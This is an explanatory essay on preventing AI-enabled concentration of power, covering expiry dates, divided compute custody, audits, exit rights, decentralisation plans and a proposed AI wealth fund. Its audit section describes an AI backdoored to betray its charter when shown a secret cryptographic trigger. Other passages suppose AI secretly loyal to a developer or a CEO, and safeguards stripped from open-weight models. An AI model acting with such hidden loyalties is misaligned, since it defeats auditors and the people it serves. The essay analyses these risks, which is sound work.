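An expiry date would force an authority to seek new consent. This works best if the authority closes unless its members vote to continue, and if its technical permissions lapse on the same day. The US national emergency over Iran, declared in 1979 and renewed every year since, shows how routine renewal can make an expiry date ineffective.

A more capable authority could defeat it with what Forethought calls "lock-in escape velocity". Leaders who are secure for 10 years use the time to make themselves secure for the next 20, and then for the next 40. Suppose they have a 10% chance of losing power in the first period, and each later period carries half the risk of the one before. Their chance of never losing power is then about 81%:

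0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × … ≈ 0.81

If the people entitled to close the authority faced a constant 10% risk of losing to it in each period, they would eventually lose. Its expiry date therefore has to come before it can overpower them.

Rotating leaders regularly makes it harder for one person to build a loyal following, but a leader can leave office and still keep power. When Russia's limit on consecutive terms stopped Vladimir Putin from running again in 2008, he became prime minister while an ally served as president, then returned to the presidency in 2012. Constitutional changes in 2020 allowed him to stay until 2036.

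AI gives leaders another way to keep power after they rotate out of office, because a new leader may inherit systems that still serve the old one. The authority would need to have these systems checked at every handover by people the outgoing leader did not appoint. Even then, permanent staff who understood the systems better than any newcomer could control the authority in practice.

### Divided custody of compute

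If several countries hold the chips and the keys to the AI, no single leader can easily take everything. The holders could still collude, or all depend on one supplier's AI for advice. Better training methods could also make a partial share sufficient. Forethought estimated in 2025 that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability was falling roughly threefold each year. At that rate:

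time until a share *s* is enough = ln(1/*s*) ÷ ln 3 years

As training becomes more efficient, a country with half of the chips could, in less than eight months, repeat alone a training run that had once needed all of them. A country with one-ninth of the chips could do so after two years. The other countries could have trained something better by then, unless they had agreed to stop. Divided custody of the chips therefore requires inspectors inside every data centre and limits that tighten as efficiency improves.

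### Outside audit

Auditors could test whether the authority's AI was loyal to its charter or to one person. Finnveden and colleagues identify a limit on such tests. Multiplying two very large prime numbers is easy, but there is no publicly known practical way to recover them from the product with ordinary computers. An AI system could behave well until someone showed it the two primes behind a particular product. Only the plotter would know them, so the auditors could not trigger the betrayal in a test.

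They suggest watching a system closely whenever it receives an input of this kind, and examining its internal computations for hidden intentions. It is uncertain how readable those computations will be in future systems. Their proposal also assumes that the testers are about as capable as the system they test, or numerous enough to make up the difference. An outside auditor with much weaker AI would not meet that condition, and an authority could keep the auditor's AI weak by limiting its access to chips. Auditors would need a guaranteed supply of computing power, and someone who could act on a bad report.

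### A right of exit

A member that can leave has some protection if the authority turns against it, and the threat of departures gives leaders a reason to treat members well. But leaders who wanted permanent power might stop members from leaving, because anyone who escaped their control could build a rival power, as Finnveden and colleagues' analysis shows.

A legal right to leave can be worthless if leaving would do a member serious harm. Under Forethought's proposal for an international project, countries outside the project that keep training frontier models would lose all AI-related trade. A member whose hospitals and power stations ran on the project's AI could hardly withstand that loss. It could credibly threaten to leave only if it had its own chips and a usable copy of some models.

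But a country could also leave to build the systems the authority was meant to prevent. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. One compromise would let members leave the authority's government but keep them bound by a short list of prohibitions. Someone would still have to enforce those prohibitions, so members could never leave completely.

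### The danger of having no central body

Power could become concentrated even without a central authority. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the first project to build AGI could become a world government by default. If its AI improved itself very quickly, the project could disarm other countries and stop them from building anything comparable. A private project might align its AI to its chief executive, who could then ignore the board and become a dictator.

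To reduce this danger, Forethought favours a project led by several democratic governments under a temporary agreement. It excludes global democracy partly because of a survey in which 64% of people across 24 countries approved of rule by a strong leader or the military, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join. Forethought says only that the possibility of a world government makes these features more desirable, not that they are best overall.

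Finnveden and colleagues suggest that it might be useful for an institution to resist all but a few accepted sources of change, such as democratic voting. It could then block a dictator without locking in society's other choices. But Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, points out that MacAskill's remedy for entrenched values itself requires a central power strong enough to stop change for a while. People would have to trust that power to let change resume.

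A central body is worth this risk only if it prevents more lock-in than it causes. Let *a* be the chance that someone else locks in power if the body does not exist, *b* the chance that someone else does so if it does exist, and *c* the chance that the body itself becomes permanent. If all these outcomes are equally bad, the body reduces the danger when:

*b* + *c* < *a*

If a central authority would cut the risk of others taking permanent control from 20% to 12%, the chance of it making its own power permanent must be below 8% for it to reduce the overall risk. Nobody has measured these chances, but they depend partly on the speed of AI progress. If one project could leave everyone else behind within months, the risk without an authority is high, and even a flawed authority might be worth having. That risk is lower if rivals can keep up, so the authority would have to be much safer.

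## Spreading AI widely instead of centralising it

To stop anyone from gaining enough of an advantage to rule everyone else, some writers would give many people and organisations their own capable AI rather than rely on a central authority. Others would widely spread the income from AI, or the ownership of the companies and computers that produce it.

### Barak's case against putting anyone in charge

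Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, argued in July 2026 that no single entity, including the AI itself, should be in charge of advanced AI. His essay *All Watched Over* takes its title from a 1967 poem that inspired California's hobbyist computer builders in the 1970s. Computers had been large, expensive machines from companies such as IBM, and many people on the left associated them with the military. The hobbyists wanted small, cheap machines that would free people from big institutions, and their work led to the Apple II and the personal computer.

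Barak admits that AI is moving towards centralisation, because developers make it more capable by using more chips, data and electricity. But he thinks people can still choose how to balance efficiency and safety against individual freedom. Governments have often cited threats to justify taking freedoms away, and some of those threats were real. There were Soviet spies in the McCarthy era, for example, but Barak thinks the loss of liberty was not justified. He would invest in safeguards and measure how well they work, without expecting perfect safety.

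He warns anyone who hopes to centralise AI first and spread it later that violent revolutions often lead to authoritarian governments. Centralising AI may similarly fail to bring about a decentralised future. If governments put all frontier AI into one project until it was safe, spreading it would then depend on the project's leaders choosing to give away the systems that made them powerful, because nobody else could force them to.

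However, governments have sometimes used central power to spread a technology. In 1956 the US government settled a monopoly case against the telephone company AT&T by requiring it to license its existing patents, including those on the transistor, without royalties. But this reduced a company's advantage, not the government's own, so Barak's warning applies much more to a body that builds and owns AI than to one that makes companies share it.

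One reader, replying to *All Watched Over*, doubted that a decentralised world would stay decentralised, because people who want money and power can reinvest their gains, unlike people who want good relationships. The reader thought society might need something like an immune system to find and stop power-seekers, which would be harder to coordinate once power was dispersed. Barak had answered a related objection by saying that people can choose how much independence to give AI. That is true, but a minority who chose differently could outgrow everyone else unless someone stopped them.

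### AI for everyone or a democratic government in charge

*On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties* (Dickens, 2026) distinguishes two plans that people call "democratising AI". One is to give many people access to AI, and the other is to have a democratic government control a single superintelligent system. The second plan would let a majority force its wishes on everybody. If 60% of voters wanted to suppress a religion, the government's AI could enforce a ban, whereas believers with their own AI would have some means of defending themselves.

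Dickens wants to preserve civil liberties, so he prefers wide access. However, nobody can simply build a superintelligence and hand it out, because whoever built it might decide to keep it. He sketches a gradual process instead:

1. Everyone gets a personal AI assistant that is capable but not superintelligent.
2. A developer makes a slightly better generation, which must not be strong enough to defeat all the existing assistants combined.
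3. Everyone gets the new generation, and the process repeats.

A developer that kept a new generation of AI for itself would risk an unwinnable conflict with the rest of the world. Dickens gives the plan perhaps a 1–10% chance of working and would much rather pause AI development. He also fears that many superintelligent systems with different goals might threaten or fight one another. The plan would also do little for animals, since factory-farmed chickens would have no AI assistants to protect them.

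The deterrent would fail if most of the assistants were secretly loyal to the developer that supplied them, so they would have to come from several developers.

### Bargaining over the information AI learns from

AI developers need information that other people produce, which could give those people some leverage. In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) propose that journalists, researchers, artists and others use this leverage by negotiating as groups.

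A news report may take months to produce, but copying it costs almost nothing, so competition pushes its price towards zero. AI adds to this pressure because it can quickly extract what is useful from public information. Once everyone can analyse the same information, most of the profit goes to whoever has the capital to act on it. Vincent and his co-authors call the extreme case a "capital singularity", in which one or a few actors hold most of the wealth, information and market power.

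Under their proposal, people would pool their information in organisations they trust, which would negotiate with developers over payment, permitted uses and reporting. For example, patients could let a company train a diagnostic model on their medical records but forbid it to use the records to set insurance prices. This would give people some control as well as money.

Competition law is one obstacle, because it may treat sellers who agree on common terms as a cartel. Vincent and colleagues want regulators to declare these groups legal. Copyright law may be a larger obstacle. In early September 2026 the US government told a court that it considers training AI on copyrighted works fair use, which requires no permission. *Big AI to humanity* (Butterick, 2026) counts 142 US lawsuits over such training, and Butterick represents the plaintiffs in eight of them. The government's view does not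 bind the courts, but if they agree with it, writers may be able to bargain only over work they can keep away from developers.

Refusing to supply information also achieves less if developers can do without it. They already have copies of much of the internet, and they can train models on problems whose answers a computer can check. Producers of news or medical data are probably in a stronger position, because their old information soon becomes less useful.

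### Public ownership of computing power

Governments and universities could own some of the chips, so that researchers and small companies would not have to rent all their computing power from a few cloud providers. The United Kingdom did this with Isambard-AI, a supercomputer with 5,448 Nvidia chips that opened at the University of Bristol in 2025. In the same year, Elon Musk's xAI had about 200,000 chips at its Colossus data centre. A public machine the size of Isambard-AI lets academics study and test models, but it is too small to train models that rival those of the largest companies.

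It could still give auditors, courts and legislatures a supply of computing power that no developer controls.

Whoever allocates the chips could favour their friends. A minister could refuse computing time to a university that was investigating the government's AI. Having several public owners would make this harder, as would having an independent panel allocate the chips, like the panels that award research grants. Vincent and colleagues doubt that public ownership would be enough, partly because AI companies have so much political influence.

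### What a citizens' fund would pay

If labour's share of income falls, people could receive some of the income from capital instead. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes a public wealth fund for this purpose. According to The Decoder, the proposal acknowledges a risk that the gains will concentrate in "a small number of firms like OpenAI".

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a far more ambitious bill on 18 June 2026. It would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest American AI companies, which they would pay in stock. According to Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the resulting fund would be worth about $7 trillion and could start by paying out 5% a year. With a population of about 335 million:

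yearly payment per person = value of fund × share paid out ÷ population

$7 trillion × 0.05 ÷ 335 million ≈ $1,045

Columbia Gorge News arrived at the same figure. The median full-time American worker earned $1,232 a week in the third quarter of 2026, or $64,064 over 52 weeks, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Usual Weekly Earnings of Wage and Salary Workers* (2026). The payment would equal about 1.6% of the median annual wage, or four days' pay.

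The table compares this with a much smaller fund and two larger ones. OpenAI has reportedly offered to donate 1% to 5% of its stock (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*). The company is worth $850 billion, according to *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026).

| Fund | Value | Yearly payment per person at 5% | Share of a median wage |
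|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI | $42.5 billion | $6 | 0.01% |
| Sanders's fund | $7 trillion | $1,045 | 1.6% |
| Sanders's fund after growing tenfold | $70 trillion | $10,448 | 16% |
| Fund that pays everyone a median wage | $429 trillion | $64,064 | 100% |

Every child would also receive the payment, so a family of four would get about $4,180 from Sanders's fund. But even that may be optimistic at first. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) explains that the fund could not sell its shares and would rely on dividends, and Sanders acknowledges that many AI firms make no profit. The fund would own half of each company, so for it to receive $350 billion, the companies would have to pay shareholders $700 billion in total. That is about ten times Anthropic's yearly revenue at its third-quarter rate.

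Roll Call thought the bill was unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress, but the idea is popular. In one survey, 69% of Americans supported making AI companies hand half of their stock to a public fund (Stanciuc, 2026, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*).

### Whether a payment gives people power

Enough income gives people some power. Someone with a year's living costs in the bank can refuse a bad job or join a long strike, but $1,045 would not last a median earner a week. A larger payment would give people more power, as long as the government could not take it away.

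A government can easily reduce a dividend it pays to residents, as happened in Alaska. The state has paid residents a yearly dividend from an oil-funded investment fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money, which cut the dividend from around $2,050 to $1,022, and the state's supreme court later ruled the veto lawful. Alaskans could vote against the governor, but their share of the fund gave them no separate right to the money.

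Sanders wants his fund to provide power as well as income. A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares and could block decisions it thought would harm the public. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. With exactly half the votes in a company, the commission could stop any proposal that needed a majority but could not pass one alone. At Anthropic, half the ordinary voting shares would carry only about 25% of the vote, unless the law overrode the founders' special share.

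Citizens would not vote on anything. If the seven-member commission decided by majority, four people could cast half the votes at every large AI company in the country. The Washington Examiner's *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy* raises this concern in its title. nonplus counts an alliance between a head of government and a leading AI company as one of the two largest routes to extreme concentration of power. Whether the commission would prevent such an alliance or make it easier would depend partly on whether the president could dismiss its members.

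Citizens could hold the shares and vote them directly. In 1992, Russia gave its citizens vouchers to exchange for shares in state companies, but many people quickly sold their vouchers for cash, and insiders and investors gained control of valuable companies cheaply. A ban on selling would prevent this, though most citizens would probably still have to delegate their votes to someone with time to follow the companies.

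A public stake also gives voters a financial reason to oppose limits on AI. If the fund grew tenfold, a safety rule that halved company dividends would cost each person more than $5,000 a year. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may be seeking insurance against regulation.

### Wide access for attackers

If everyone has powerful AI, that includes people who want to attack a hospital's computers or make a biological weapon. Safeguards built into a model offer limited protection. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* notes that some developers release models without safeguards, and that users can cheaply remove them from other models, especially downloadable (open-weight) ones. It is also hard to remove only the harmful abilities, because the ability to find security flaws, for example, can help either an attacker or a defender.

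Even very rare misuse becomes likely with enough users. Suppose a billion people have AI that could help with a catastrophic attack, and one in ten million of them tries, for a total of 100 attempts. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If better defences reduce each attempt's chance to 0.1%, the chance of at least one success falls to about 10%.

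Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call such resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect highly capable models to stay widely available, so making models safe and restricting access will not be enough. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) divides the remaining work into avoiding harm, defending against it and remedying it. For example, an electricity company could keep its most important controls off the internet, use AI to fix flaws in the rest of its software, and store spare transformers to restore power after an attack.

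Kapoor and colleagues also expect people and organisations to change more slowly than AI does. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute) gives an example of why. A tool for predicting sepsis appeared accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals, and such failures make hospitals cautious about adopting more complex systems. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that adoption can be slow but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor use this to understate AI's impact.

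Misuse could be more dangerous if defenders adopt AI more slowly than attackers. A hospital has to test a new defensive system before relying on it, while an attacker can try a new tool the day it appears. The case for resilience is strongest in software, where defenders can use AI to find flaws first and send repairs to millions of machines. It is weaker against an engineered virus, which could spread while factories were still making the vaccine. A plan for wide access would therefore probably need exceptions for some biological abilities, and someone to decide what those exceptions cover.

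Better defences make wide access to AI safer, but they are not by themselves a reason to prefer it, because they would be just as useful if a few governments controlled AI.

### Large data centres and unequal computing power

The personal computer spread power because households could afford a useful machine. Older AI models also become much cheaper to train. At the threefold yearly gain in training efficiency that Forethought estimated, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $1.2 million in four years, even if chips do not get cheaper. A small organisation could then afford it, but the owners of the largest data centres would have better models by that time. Vincent and colleagues similarly object to relying on open models, which may remain behind the best private ones and may be most profitable for people who already have capital.

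Equal access to the best model would not be enough to prevent power from concentrating, because some people could run far more copies than others. A tenant with one copy might be in a dispute with a landlord who can run 10,000. One copy is probably enough to explain the lease, but the party with more copies has a large advantage in contests such as searching for security flaws or lobbying every member of a legislature.

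The same inequality limits how far AI can safely advance at each step of Dickens's plan. Suppose one developer owns a share *s* of the world's computing power, and its new model is *m* times as effective per chip as the one everybody else has. If strength is simply effectiveness multiplied by computing power, the developer can defeat everyone else combined when:

*m* > (1 − *s*) ÷ *s*

| Developer's share of computing power | Improvement that lets it defeat the rest | Time needed if capability doubles yearly | Time needed if it doubles monthly |
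|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 times | 38 months | 3.2 months |
| 25% | 3 times | 19 months | 7 weeks |
| 40% | 1.5 times | 7 months | 18 days |

Google has around a quarter of the AI computing power sold since 2022, so the middle row is plausible. The calculation also assumes that everyone else unites against the developer. If the owners of only half the remaining computing power did, a developer with a 25% share would need an improvement of just 1.5 times. Spreading the models would therefore protect people much better if someone also limited how much computing power one owner could hold.

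### How much central enforcement this would need

Dickens concludes that his gradual plan would be no easier to arrange than a pause. Countries would still need a binding agreement to keep progress slow and to forbid AI that rapidly improves itself. Inspectors would have to monitor the chips, and other countries would need a way to shut down the data centres of anyone who broke the rules. Someone would also have to make developers release each new generation of AI.

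This is similar to Aguirre's system for controlling chips, and whoever held the switches could abuse them. The main difference is that the public would have capable AI while the system operated. People could use it to examine the authority's decisions and would be harder to overpower, so the authority would have more difficulty making its rule permanent.

The economic measures need fewer new institutions. A legislature could legalise collective bargaining over information and pay for public computers from an ordinary budget. Taking half of the stock of the largest AI companies would require much more compulsion, but a national government would still have enough power to do it. None of these measures, however, would stop a developer that was about to get far ahead of everyone else.

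A government can cut off access to an AI model that runs on a company's servers by ordering the company to do so. In 2026 the US government told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its two most capable models. Within hours Anthropic had disabled them for every customer, according to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*. People who had downloaded an open-weight model could keep using it despite such an order. But no government could recall their copies if the model turned out to help people make biological weapons.
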